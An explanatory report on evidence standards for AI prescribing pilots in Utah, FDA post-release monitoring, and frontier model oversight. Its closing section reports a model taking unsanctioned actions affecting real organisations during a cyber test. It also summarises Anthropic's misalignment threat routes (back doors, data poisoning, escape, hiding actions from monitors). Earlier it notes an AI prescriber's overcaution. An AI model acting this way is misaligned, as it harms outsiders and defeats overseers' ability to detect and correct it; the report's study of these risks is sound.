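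The state tightened the pilot afterwards. It removed flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a headache drug. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed that anyone renewing a blood thinner first answer questions about bleeding, recent painkillers and planned procedures. Any worrying answer would send the case to a physician. The first fill would last only 30 days, and the patient would have to see a physician at about day 90.

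In its memorandum, the office also defends the pilot by comparing it with ordinary care. Doctors covering for a colleague often approve refills from a queue without looking closely at recent test results, and Utah pharmacists can already give a 30-day emergency refill from their own records. The office cites an estimate that about 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed. These are fair reasons not to hold the AI to a standard that no clinic meets, but the office concedes that missing records matter most in long-term illness.

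In March, Stanford Law School reported that Utah had no plans for an independent evaluation. The state has since started one, according to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* slides for the medical board. An independent evaluation matters because Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing in the first five months. The slides report that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other.

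The American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to the board in June that agreement rates do not by themselves show that the AI is safe to use alone, and asked for independent, peer-reviewed evidence on whether the AI misses important problems. Doctronic told The Philadelphia Inquirer that it planned to publish peer-reviewed studies later in the year.

### Pilots with pass marks

By October 2026, Utah had pilots with Legion Health, August AI and Nolla Health in addition to Doctronic's (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). Legion renews psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants. Nolla's AI goes further by diagnosing mild to moderate acne in adults and issuing new prescriptions from a short list of creams and other topical treatments. It must hand over the case if it finds a "hard stop" such as pregnancy or severe acne.

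*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) gives Nolla's steps as 100 and 500 patients. The Utah Department of Commerce gives Legion's steps.

| Pilot | Review before sending | Review of every case afterwards | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | First 250 patients, now 250 prescriptions per medication group | Next 1,000 patients | None in the agreement |
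| Legion | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Over 98% agreement, then over 99% |
| Nolla | First 100 patients | Up to the 500th patient | At least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops |

According to Becker's, Nolla's later supervision is a weekly sample. In the state's general description of such pilots, the sample is monthly and at least 10%, and two independent physicians approve each prescription in the first stage.

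Doctronic's 91% and 97% would both have failed Legion's first test. The comparison is a little unfair because Doctronic covers a much wider range of drugs, and a cautious physician who asks for a blood test counts as disagreeing. But Doctronic has no pass mark, so nobody can say in advance what result would keep it in phase one.

A product can pass a demanding test by chance even if its long-run performance is below the required standard. Legion could have four disagreements in 250 requests and still exceed 98% agreement. If physicians would disagree with the AI 3% of the time in the long run, the AI would still have about a one in eight chance of passing.

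### How much can a clean record prove?

Suppose a product has no failures in *n* independent cases. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate compatible with that record, at the usual 95% level, is the *p* that makes this chance 5%. For small rates, it is about 3/*n*, a shortcut known as the rule of three.

Each upper bound in the table is the highest failure rate that remains plausible after a run of cases without a failure. After 100 such cases, for example, the bound is 3%. A product that fails 3% of the time has a slightly less than 5% chance of getting through 100 cases without a failure, and a product that fails more often has an even smaller chance. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero.

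| Clean cases | Upper bound on failure rate | Failures per million renewals at that rate | The same if reviewers catch only 80% of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 | 37,500 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 12,000 | 15,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 | 3,750 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 125 |

A thousand supervised cases without a failure may be reassuring for a clinic that renews 2,000 prescriptions a year, since the upper bound is then six failures a year. A company that hopes to serve several states could renew a million prescriptions a year, and the same record would be compatible with up to 3,000 failures. That many might be tolerable for antihistamines, but not for blood thinners.

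The last column accounts for reviewers who miss some failures. If physicians notice only 80% of failures, a clean record bounds the rate of failures they would notice at 3/*n*, so the bound on all failures is 3.75/*n*. If they notice half, the bound is 6/*n*.

It takes more cases to show that the AI is no worse than doctors. Suppose doctors wrongly renew 1% of prescriptions and the AI wrongly renews 2%. With the usual two-sided 5% test and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number of cases needed in each group is about

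(1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98] ÷ (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 2,300.

That means 2,300 renewals by doctors and another 2,300 by the AI. Telling a rate of 0.1% from one of 0.2% would take about 23,500 in each group. Utah's best argument for its pilot is that ordinary renewals are also imperfect, but the pilot has no group of renewals handled by doctors alone, so the state can't make this comparison however many cases it collects. Doing so would require the kind of trial described earlier.

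### When 1,000 cases are worth less than 1,000

The rule of three assumes that each case is a separate test of the product, but many are not. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many patients come straight back to renew a second or third drug. If the AI misunderstood a patient's kidney disease the first time, it could make the same mistake on all three renewals. Statisticians adjust for this clustering by dividing the number of cases by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the average number of cases per patient and ρ measures how alike one patient's cases are, from 0 to 1. With 1,000 renewals from 400 patients and a ρ of 0.5, the record is equivalent to about 570 independent cases, and the upper bound rises from 0.3% to about 0.5%.

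The people using the service may also change. The first to try an AI prescriber may be younger, healthier or more comfortable describing their symptoms in writing than later users, and the state's memorandum lists this unknown self-selection as a reason the state can't yet characterise the pilot's safety. Doctronic hopes to add diabetes drugs and weight-loss injections later. A clean record with healthy 40-year-olds taking one blood pressure tablet is weak evidence that the service would be safe for 75-year-olds taking eight drugs.

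The product can change too. Doctronic's other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals now that physicians have found it overcautious. The system used to pass these additional renewals to a doctor, so its earlier record of approvals contains few cases like them. The agreement's counts make sense only if a change like this sends the affected cases back to full review. The state is at least in no hurry for the change, writing of the overcaution that "we aren't rushing to see that happen".

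The most serious problem is that the original rule pooled results across drugs. It could have moved all of the roughly 190 drugs to phase two after 250 patients, an average of barely more than one patient per drug. The 1.2% bound applies only to the mix of drugs those patients requested. If five of the 250 renewals were for blood thinners and all went well, those results would still be compatible with a 45% failure rate for blood thinners.

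Moving each medication group separately is an improvement, but a group can still include drugs with very different risks. The agreement's drug list puts aspirin in the same class as the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. Its inflammation and pain class includes cetirizine, a hay fever tablet, and prednisone, a steroid that can raise blood sugar and weaken bones. If Utah's groups follow these classes, 250 renewals, mostly for aspirin, could move apixaban to phase two.

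Nolla's rule about hard stops has a similar weakness. Suppose 25 of its first 500 patients have a condition that should stop the software, and it catches all 25. Only those 25 patients test whether it catches hard stops, so it could still miss about 11% of such patients in the long run. Several hundred realistic simulated patients with hard stops would give a better estimate.

A gate can instead take uncertainty into account. In *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents*, Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026) let a diagnostic AI skip review only if the lower end of the uncertainty range for its accuracy was at least 95%. On a set of patients with acute abdominal pain, the AI was right in 96.7% of the cases it would have handled alone, but the uncertainty range went down to 94.0%, so the system had to repeat each consultation five times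 and look for a consensus. When the researchers moved to a wider range of specialties, or removed imaging results from liver patients' records, the gate sent every case to a clinician.

This test used stored cases and a small model, so it is only weak evidence of how well the method would work with live patients. But the rule is easy to apply elsewhere. If Legion had to show with 95% confidence that its agreement rate was above 98%, it could have at most one disagreement in its first 250 requests, compared with four under the present rule. A company with more disagreements could continue under full review until the range became narrow enough.

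### Do the reviewers catch the errors?

All these calculations use the physician's verdict as a test of the AI. If physicians approve whatever the software recommends, a high agreement rate doesn't show that the recommendations are correct. The American College of Physicians raises this concern about automation bias in its letter but cites no study that measures it.

Doctronic's reviewers questioned 9% of the recommended renewals and disagreed with nearly a third of the escalations. These rates are evidence that the reviewers didn't always defer to the AI, but they don't measure what share of its errors the reviewers caught. For example, a physician might often ask for a recent blood test and still overlook a dangerous drug interaction.

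The clinicians in the Kenyan trial made the opposite mistake, often ignoring sound advice, but they were seeing patients in person. Approving refills from a queue is more repetitive, and a reviewer's attention probably fades after 200 uneventful approvals. If so, the later part of a clean record is weaker evidence than the earlier part.

Reviewers can also miss problems that don't appear in the information they're given. Doctronic's physicians judged whether a renewal was appropriate based on what the AI had gathered. If the software never asked about black stools, a sign of internal bleeding, or the patient didn't mention them, the physician would review the same reassuring information the software had used and would probably agree with it. A full medical record might reveal a new diagnosis or a bad kidney result, but Surescripts only shows what pharmacies dispensed. The state's memorandum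 recommends that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records, without requiring it. The AI could therefore agree with physicians as often as they agree with each other, even when all of them are missing the same important information.

A pilot could measure some of this by planting errors in the review queue. If physicians caught 160 of 200, the catch rate would be 80%, with an uncertainty range of about 74% to 85%, and the state could loosen its bounds accordingly. Serious errors would need a separate count, since physicians may be better at spotting a wrong dose than a missing question. A physician who hasn't seen the AI's recommendation could also retake the history for a sample of real patients, with the full record open. This takes longer than glancing at a summary, but a few hundred such cases would probably be more informative than several thousand quick approvals.

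### Frequent mild errors and rare severe ones

Staged release is good at finding frequent errors. If the AI made a visible mistake in 5% of renewals, the chance of seeing none in 250 would be about three in a million. If the error rate were 1%, that chance would be 8%. Doctronic's first five months already revealed the most common fault, excessive caution, at little risk to anyone. For hay fever tablets or acne creams, where most mistakes are mild and easy to undo, a few hundred well-reviewed cases per group seem enough to move to checking afterwards. Nolla's steps are therefore easier to defend than Doctronic's, even though they are shorter, because the restriction to topical treatments protects its patients more than the case count does.

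The same record provides almost no evidence about rare severe errors. If the AI caused serious harm in one renewal out of 10,000, it would still have an 88% chance of getting through all 1,250 cases in Doctronic's first two phases without causing any. A clean record therefore barely distinguishes such an AI from a perfectly safe one, even though it would seriously harm about 100 patients over a million renewals.

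A company with many customers could plausibly collect 30,000 clean cases. If a physician needs three minutes per renewal, 30,000 renewals would take 1,500 hours, less than a year's work for one doctor. But the cases have to involve the drug in question. If blood thinners make up 2% of renewals, Doctronic would have to handle 1.5 million renewals to collect 30,000 for blood thinners. Its physicians would also have to notice nearly every error.

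Case counts therefore can't justify removing the physician from blood thinner renewals any time soon. The bleeding questions and the day-90 visit that Utah proposed would reduce the risk before enough cases accumulate. If blood thinners really are 2% of renewals, Doctronic could also keep a physician's approval for them and still automate the other 98%.

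## Can monitoring after release make up for thin evidence before it?

Utah let Doctronic's AI start renewing prescriptions with little evidence about renewals because physicians would check its work. The FDA is considering a similar approach nationwide. In its August 2026 discussion paper, the agency asks whether to "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a generative AI device's benefits and risks in exchange for closer monitoring after release. According to Arnold & Porter, the reasoning is that nobody can test an open-ended product thoroughly in advance and that the product may change later anyway. Medical Device Network reports that the FDA has also noted that tests on past cases and fixed benchmarks are not designed to predict behaviour in a changing setting.

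### The monitoring the FDA has in mind

The simplest option is to repeat the pre-release benchmark tests with the same pass marks. If the insulin tool got 97% of dose calculations right in January and 91% in June, something in the product has changed. But the test cases stay the same, so repeating them can't show that the patients have changed.

Independent clinicians could also review a sample of real conversations and outputs. They would notice both kinds of change, but only in the cases they read and only if the record contains the information they need.

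The remaining option is to look for *drift*, a gradual change in a product's inputs, outputs or performance. RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices* reports that the agency wants ways to detect changes in inputs and outputs. Software can check every conversation for such changes at little expense. It might show that the chest-pain tool used to send 14% of people to hospital and now sends 9%. Someone would still have to work out whether the tool had stopped sending people there unnecessarily or had started missing heart attacks.

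The FDA asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of this work, according to Innolitics, a consultancy. Innolitics proposed one such system at the FDA's advisory meeting in November 2024. A model would generate test data for each site and compare the expected answers with the device's outputs every night. This could work well for dose arithmetic but would be weaker for judgement, because the supervising model may miss the same errors as the product, especially if both come from the same developer.

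### Who wants the exchange?

Innolitics, which sells regulatory services to device makers, strongly supports requiring less evidence before release in exchange for more monitoring afterward. It argues that a serious manufacturer will monitor its product anyway, and that the shift saves companies money while giving the FDA more evidence. The FDA probably does get more evidence in total, but the evidence arrives later, and the patients who use the product in the meantime bear the risk.

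The idea of using monitoring after release to make up for limited earlier evidence predates generative AI. According to Lenz, FDA guidance on premarket approval and De Novo classification already says the agency may authorise a device despite remaining questions about its effectiveness if data will be collected after release. In her experience, the agency has been "reluctant to adopt this trade-off". She adds that if the FDA accepted it for generative AI, it might do the same for other devices.

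Comments on an earlier FDA request, dated 30 September 2025 (Crowell & Moring, *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*), show how hard it would be to secure the monitoring. According to MedTech Dive, the trade group AdvaMed warned against "duplicative or prescriptive" new requirements and called existing quality rules robust. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association argued that a locked model, which doesn't change on its own, may not need monitoring after release at all. The American Hospital Association wanted manufacturers to do the monitoring because hospitals, especially rural ones, may lack the staff. It also wanted more monitoring for riskier devices. The American College of Surgeons also wanted vendors to do the monitoring.

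Dan Noyes, a healthcare AI strategist with a chronic illness, asked that patients be told how AI affects their care and when a model is updated. Andrea Downing of the Light Collective, a patients' rights group, asked the FDA to count extra visits, delays and distress, which rarely appear in reports.

Other proposals call for narrower monitoring. Paragon Health Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (2025) favours leaving most AI devices under the general safety rules and concentrating on unpredictable ones with a medium or high risk of harm. Makers of these devices would either monitor performance or periodically rerun the tests from the original review. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also wants controls after release to match a device's risk.

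So the device industry has reason to like lighter requirements before release, while its main lobby groups resist general requirements afterwards. Accepting less evidence before release in exchange for more monitoring afterwards makes sense only if the FDA can enforce both sets of requirements. The agency can already order surveillance of some devices, including those whose failure would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences, but Lenz thinks the new monitoring ideas may require additional legal powers. If the FDA relaxed its premarket requirements before it had those powers, patients could lose existing protection without getting the monitoring meant to replace it. The Paragon Health Institute also notes that former FDA commissioner Robert Califf has said the agency cannot oversee AI after release on its own.

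### Will anyone report the errors?

The FDA relies heavily on reports of individual events. A manufacturer that learns its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury normally has 30 days to tell the agency. The same applies to a malfunction that would be likely to cause such harm if it happened again. Hospitals must report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer, within ten working days. Reporting is voluntary for doctors' offices and patients. Nearly 30% of device reports miss their deadline, according to a study listed in Medtech Insight's *Generative AI Devices The Focus Of First FDA Digital Health Advisory Committee*.

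These rules work best for a device that visibly breaks, but a language model's wrong answer usually looks like a right one. Fraser cites a study in which leading models described medical images they had not been given, at rates from 0% to 100%. Staff also often don't know what mistakes to look for. Only 7% of the 41 randomised trials of machine learning that he cites reported details of the errors.

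Suppose the chest-pain tool tells a man that he has probably strained a muscle, and two days later he has a heart attack. A doctor treats him at a hospital that has never used the tool and has no reason to ask about a chatbot. To report the error, someone would have to learn about the conversation, obtain it, judge the advice wrong and conclude that better advice would probably have helped. Even then, the maker may be unable to reproduce the answer because the model replies differently each time or has since been updated.

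If a clinician acted on a model's output, the hospital may record the error as the clinician's. The American Hospital Association has asked the FDA to add AI-specific risks to its reporting system, but this would help only if staff suspect the software. Even complete reports would give only the number of known harms, not the rate, unless the maker also disclosed how often people used the product.

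Babic, Cohen and colleagues examined the FDA's public database of these reports in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025). They found fewer than 1,000 reports for AI devices authorised from 2010 to 2023, most of them about a few products, and concluded that the system was not sufficient to assess the devices' safety. The low number could mean that the devices rarely cause harm, or that people rarely recognise the devices' errors.

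Recalls are somewhat more informative, because a company or the FDA has at least identified a fault. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), Lee, Patel and colleagues linked 950 authorised AI devices to recall records. Sixty of the devices had a total of 182 recalls, about 43% of them within a year of authorisation. The most common cause was a diagnostic or measurement error. Devices whose makers had reported no clinical validation were more likely to be recalled.

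This suggests that thin evidence before release causes problems later, but it doesn't prove that a clinical study would have prevented the recalls. Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices but accounted for over 90% of the recalls, so the type of company matters too, perhaps because large companies have more customers to notice faults. A software recall can also be a correction sent over the internet rather than a withdrawal. Supporters of the exchange could fairly say that companies found many of these faults quickly. Sceptics could reply that a study before release could often have found faults that surface within a year.

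Few companies seem ready to do the monitoring that would make up for thin evidence before release. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after release. Some companies without such a plan may still monitor their products under internal procedures, since all device makers have to handle complaints. But waiting for complaints is a much weaker form of monitoring than measuring performance.

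### How quickly could monitoring detect a decline?

Dolin and colleagues describe current monitoring as manual, sporadic and reactive. They propose formal statistical tests with error rates set in advance. One set would detect a change in the data, and another would check whether the change had made the product worse.

The data a model receives after release can change in several ways. Patients may become older while the right answer for each patient stays the same (*covariate shift*). A disease may become more common, as flu does in winter (*label shift*). Or the right answer for the same patient may change (*concept drift*). If a new guideline lowers the safe dose of a drug, renewing a prescription at the old dose becomes wrong even though the patient and the software are unchanged. This is a good reason to monitor even locked models.

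The test for performance starts by assuming that the product's accuracy has fallen since before release by no more than the clinic considers acceptable. It raises an alarm if the new data would be unlikely under that assumption. Making false alarms rarer also makes the test slower to detect an unacceptable drop.

Suppose the clinics in the earlier examples renew 2,000 prescriptions a week and 2% of the renewals are wrong. Each week a reviewer checks a random 100 and catches every error among them, which is an optimistic assumption. The table compares two alarm rules. The delays include the week of the alarm.

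| Alarm if the reviewer finds | False alarms while the rate stays at 2% | Average delay if the rate rises to 3% | Average delay if it rises to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more errors | One every 20 weeks | 5.5 weeks | 1.8 weeks |
| 6 or more errors | One every 65 weeks | 12.4 weeks | 2.6 weeks |

The stricter rule saves staff from investigating about two false alarms a year, but it is slow to detect a modest rise in errors. If the error rate rose to 5%, the clinics would issue about 160 extra wrong renewals before the alarm. If it rose only to 3%, they would issue about 250, because the rise would take much longer to detect.

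The clinics could shorten the delay by reviewing more cases. They could also use a CUSUM chart, one of the methods Dolin and colleagues mention, which adds up small excesses from week to week. Weekly counts of five, four and five errors would never trigger the six-error rule, but they would soon trigger an alarm on a CUSUM chart.

Averages can hide harm to a particular group, so the clinics might want separate tests for groups such as patients over 80 and patients with kidney disease. More tests mean more false alarms. With 20 groups, 100 reviews in each and the six-error rule, the clinics would get at least one false alarm in about one week in four. Statistical methods can control this, but the clinics would still need 2,000 reviews a week, which is as many cases as they renew.

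Dolin and colleagues' proposal covers models that predict or classify, but not language models. Even for these simpler tools, they note, the correct answers often arrive late, cost a lot to obtain or never arrive. For the chest-pain tool, the clinics would need to know what happened to the people who were advised to stay at home. They could ring a random sample two weeks later, but they might not reach some of those who had become seriously ill or died.

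Reviewing samples hardly works for rare errors. Suppose severe errors rise from one to five in every 10,000 renewals. The clinics would make about one severe error a week, but a reviewer who reads 100 cases a week would take about 20 weeks on average to see one.

Monitoring is a good supplement to a sound initial test but a much less satisfactory replacement for one, and better statistics can't change that. These monitoring tests compare a product with its own past performance, which is uncertain when there was little evidence before release. If the maker found two errors in 100 cases, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%. A product that was wrong 6% of the time from the start would show no drift if that rate stayed the same. To find out whether its error rate was too high, the clinics would have to measure its errors against a fixed limit. They would in effect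 be doing the study that the maker skipped, with patients who already rely on the product.

### When the model underneath changes

A predetermined change control plan is the FDA's main tool for letting AI devices change after authorisation. In the plan, the maker lists the changes and their tests and assesses the benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan and the maker follows it, the maker can release those changes without another submission. A change outside the plan may need a new submission.

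Suppose the maker of the autonomous eye test wants to support a new camera. Its plan might require it to photograph 500 patients with both cameras and show that the software catches as much disease with the new one. If the software catches less, the maker doesn't release the update and clinics keep using the old camera. The plan works because the maker knows what will change, decides when to change it, and can keep the old version if the test goes badly.

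All of this may be false when a product depends on another company's model. The supplier decides what to change, often for reasons unrelated to medicine, so the device maker can't describe the change in advance and may not even know that it has happened. If the new version fails the test and the supplier has already withdrawn the old one, the maker has to choose between a worse product and none.

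The FDA's quality regulation also leaves a gap. Lenz explains that it requires new verification when a design changes after release. A supplier's unannounced update, or gradual drift with no identifiable change, may never trigger that requirement.

The FDA has asked how makers could detect and respond to supplier updates, and mentions contracts and technical controls, according to Covington. Innolitics advises companies to negotiate notice of changes and *version pinning*, which fixes the exact model a product uses. It has also suggested rerunning a performance test nightly to catch unannounced updates. If a product normally passes 95% of 500 test cases, random variation in its answers should move the score by about a percentage point at most, so a fall of four points would stand out. But an update that damaged only the advice on one rare drug interaction might change just one of the 500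 answers, or none.

Pinning is the better protection because it lets the maker test a new version before patients use it, but it lasts only as long as the supplier keeps the old version running. A sensible contract would require the supplier to keep both versions available for several months, long enough for the kind of bridging study described earlier. A maker could also run an open-weight model on its own computers and control the timing of every change, though it might have to accept a weaker model.

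The FDA's proposed confidential master files would give the agency information that the device maker may not have. Innolitics says a file could cover the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures in healthcare, its benchmark results for different groups and its safeguards. It could also record whether audit logs are available and what the developer has promised about notifying users of updates. A device maker could cite the file in its own submission if the developer agreed. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that filing wouldn't authorise the model for any medical use, and that the device maker would still have to show that its product is safe and effective.

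The promise to give notice may be the most useful item on that list for monitoring, but confidentiality limits its value. If a developer tells only the FDA about an update, the company whose insulin tool depends on the model won't know to test it, so the notice has to reach that company before the update does. The FDA also acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose". Innolitics thinks a file could help a developer win healthcare customers, but that is unlikely to persuade a developer that isn't seeking them.

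The FDA could create a stronger incentive by accepting thinner evidence before release only if the device maker has a pinned model, advance notice of updates and a tested fallback. Developers that offered those terms would then be more attractive to device makers. Without those terms, the FDA would be relying on monitoring of a product whose most important part, the model, is outside the maker's control.

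### A live test of the exchange

The FDA is trying something close to this exchange in a pilot called Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO). Companies in the pilot can collect real-world data while exempt from premarket authorisation, according to MedTech Dive. The FDA announced the pilot in December 2025 to run alongside a Medicare programme that ties payment for treating chronic conditions to patients' results. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent.

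Some features of therapy suit monitoring. Patients can fill in a short questionnaire before every call, so their scores could reveal within weeks that a product was making many of them worse. Limbic can keep transcripts for clinicians to review. A patient can usually recover from a clumsy session about sleep or switch to another form of care.

But good results from such a pilot would be easy to misread. People tend to seek help when they feel worst, and many improve without treatment. Some also leave because the service isn't helping. Suppose 1,000 people start with an average depression score of 15, and the 600 still calling after two months average 10. The drop could come from the therapy, from the passage of time, or from the other 400 leaving. More monitoring of the remaining 600 wouldn't separate these causes. The pilot would need to follow up the people who left and compare callers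 with similar people who hadn't started, for example by randomly assigning start dates if there is a queue.

The most serious risk is that the voice agent misses a caller's hint that they are thinking about suicide. That failure may be rare, and the company may never learn of it if the person stops calling, so thousands of completed questionnaires would provide little reassurance. Limbic, or any company offering this kind of therapy, should have to test crisis calls in simulation before release and have a human ready to take over, however lenient the FDA is about evidence that the therapy works.

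### When is the exchange sound?

Limbic's case suggests that the FDA should accept monitoring after release in place of earlier evidence for particular uncertainties, not for a whole product. It is reasonable to release a product before knowing exactly how much it helps or how often it makes mild mistakes, if these questions can be answered quickly once people use it, but much less reasonable to release it before knowing whether it misses emergencies.

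Monitoring after release best makes up for thin evidence before it when errors are frequent enough to measure, someone will notice them, and the harm can be undone. Using a model to draft visit notes largely meets these conditions, provided clinicians check the drafts against recordings in a random sample of visits. If the model starts leaving out allergies, reviewers should find out within weeks, and doctors can correct the notes. But another doctor could rely on a bad note before it is corrected, so clinics should also test for missing allergies before release.

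Monitoring after release works badly when harm is rare, delayed, hidden or permanent. A model that overlooks early signs of cancer might appear safe for years, because the patients whose cancer it missed would be diagnosed later and elsewhere. A fault in a model's advice on blood thinners may first show up when a patient bleeds, too late to help that patient. Advice about chest pain has nearly all of these problems, so no plausible amount of monitoring would make it acceptable to skip a trial before release.

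Supporters of the exchange could object that this standard ignores the harm of delay. If a product would prevent ten deaths a month, waiting for a two-year trial would mean 240 preventable deaths. But this calculation assumes that the product saves lives, which is what the trial is meant to test. If the product instead caused ten extra deaths a month and monitoring took two years to reveal it, 240 people would die because of the release. The objection is strongest where people currently have no care and earlier tests give good reason to expect a benefit. There, a limited release with some patients randomly assigned to wait would give some people faster access and provide better evidence than ordinary monitoring.

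Even when harms are easy to see, monitoring protects patients only if someone acts on what it finds. The FDA can order a recall when a device is reasonably likely to cause serious harm or death, but companies carry out most recalls voluntarily. Withdrawing a product also gets harder as more people use it. A clinic that has let nurses go because the software handles renewals can't easily switch it off, and its managers will be tempted to dismiss warnings as false alarms.

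The FDA could authorise a product for a limited number of patients and a fixed period, after which permission lapses unless the maker has produced the promised evidence. The maker would agree beforehand on the error rate at which new enrolment stops, send the data to an independent reviewer, and pay for a working alternative if the product has to be withdrawn. A maker confident in its product should find these terms easier to accept than a large trial. If it refuses them, the FDA has good reason to ask for the trial.

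## Do these standards carry over to frontier model oversight?

The FDA can insist on a trial because it can keep a device off the market, but no agency has that power over a new frontier model. In the EU and the United States, the developer decides when to release one, and the evidence it gathers mainly supports that decision. The people who oversee frontier models also worry about different harms than a device regulator, who might worry about an eye test that misses disease. They worry that a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power company's computers. They also worry about *misalignment*, in which a model acts against the wishes of the people running it.

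### What developers produce before release

Developers use *capability tests* to find out what a model can do at its best. These tests are reassuring only as long as the model fails them. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, the nonprofit evaluator METR gave it 38 of its hardest software tasks. METR (2026) would have needed harder tasks to put an upper limit on the model's abilities. It concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on past trends and a little extra information from Anthropic.

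In *red-teaming*, testers try to make a model do something harmful, either with a fixed list of prompts or by adapting to its replies. In simulated agent tasks, they give the model tools and a job and watch how it behaves. Unlike giving bad advice to a simulated patient, these tasks can harm outsiders. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately left internet access on, which is no longer its standard practice. Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off, so the result applies to the model, not the product customers use.

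A *risk report* combines such results into an argument about how much danger remains. Most of the people who check it do so at the developer's invitation. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and announces that a METR team has started to receive employee-like access. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR also assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally.

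### What the rules require

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, describes one way for developers of the most capable models to meet their duties under the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. A developer that signs must define levels of risk in advance, largely by what a model can do, then test the model and explain to the EU's AI Office why the remaining risk is acceptable. The developer normally needs outside evaluators too, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find qualified evaluators.

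California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on public disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment, including how much outsiders were involved, though the law doesn't require outside involvement.

Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start a month before there are agreed standards to audit against.

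| Rule | Evidence | Outside check | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Preset risk levels, tests, report to the AI Office | Outside evaluators, with exceptions | No prior approval; the Commission can later have a model restricted or withdrawn |
| SB 53 | Public framework and risk summary | Disclosure only | No prior approval; fines of up to $1 million per violation |
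| White House accord | Internal controls, with standards to follow | Outside auditors | None |

The US government also examines some models itself. CGTN (2026) reported that an executive order in June 2026 provided for government access to powerful models. But in August the White House was keeping its evaluation framework private, and Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that critics had warned that Washington might be deciding who gets a head start. A regulator has good reason to keep test questions secret, but much less reason to hide the standard models must meet.

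### Anthropic's claim that misalignment risk was low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is the best public example of this kind of evidence under scrutiny. The report concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Anthropic's models was low as of 15 July. Earlier that year, Anthropic had called the risk very low, though higher than for previous models.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, goes through the argument claim by claim. Anthropic lists eight routes to catastrophe, which include undermining safety research, planting back doors in code, poisoning the training data of future models and escaping from the company's computers. It then divides the risk into three parts:

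- misalignment that the company already knows about
- unknown misalignment that would appear in a wide range of situations
- unknown misalignment that would appear only in particular situations

For each part, the risk is the probability that the misalignment exists, times the harm it would do, times the share of that harm that safeguards would not prevent.

Much of the evidence concerns the models' ability to conceal what they do. In tests, they were poor at reasoning without writing their thoughts down, at disguising their actions and at misbehaving selectively. Anthropic also cites its experience with earlier models, an assessment of the new models' behaviour and its monitoring of how staff use them. It thought these claims together implied a very low risk, but rated it "low" to allow for uncertainty.

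A weak point is that the three factors depend on each other. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden tendency, and monitoring would miss it 10% of the time. Multiplying these gives a 1% chance of an undetected dangerous tendency. But a model that had hidden the tendency from its testers would probably be good at hiding it from the monitors too. If they would miss it 80% of the time, the chance is 8%. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if the models had strong covert abilities. Mowshowitz similarly objects to the claim that safeguards would be somewhat likely to limit the harm from unknown, pervasive misalignment, arguing that a company is unlikely to have dealt with a problem it hasn't noticed.

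In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that their best guess, in line with Anthropic's view, was that the risk was low. Their main reason was that the models' capabilities were still limited, not that the safeguards or alignment training were good enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

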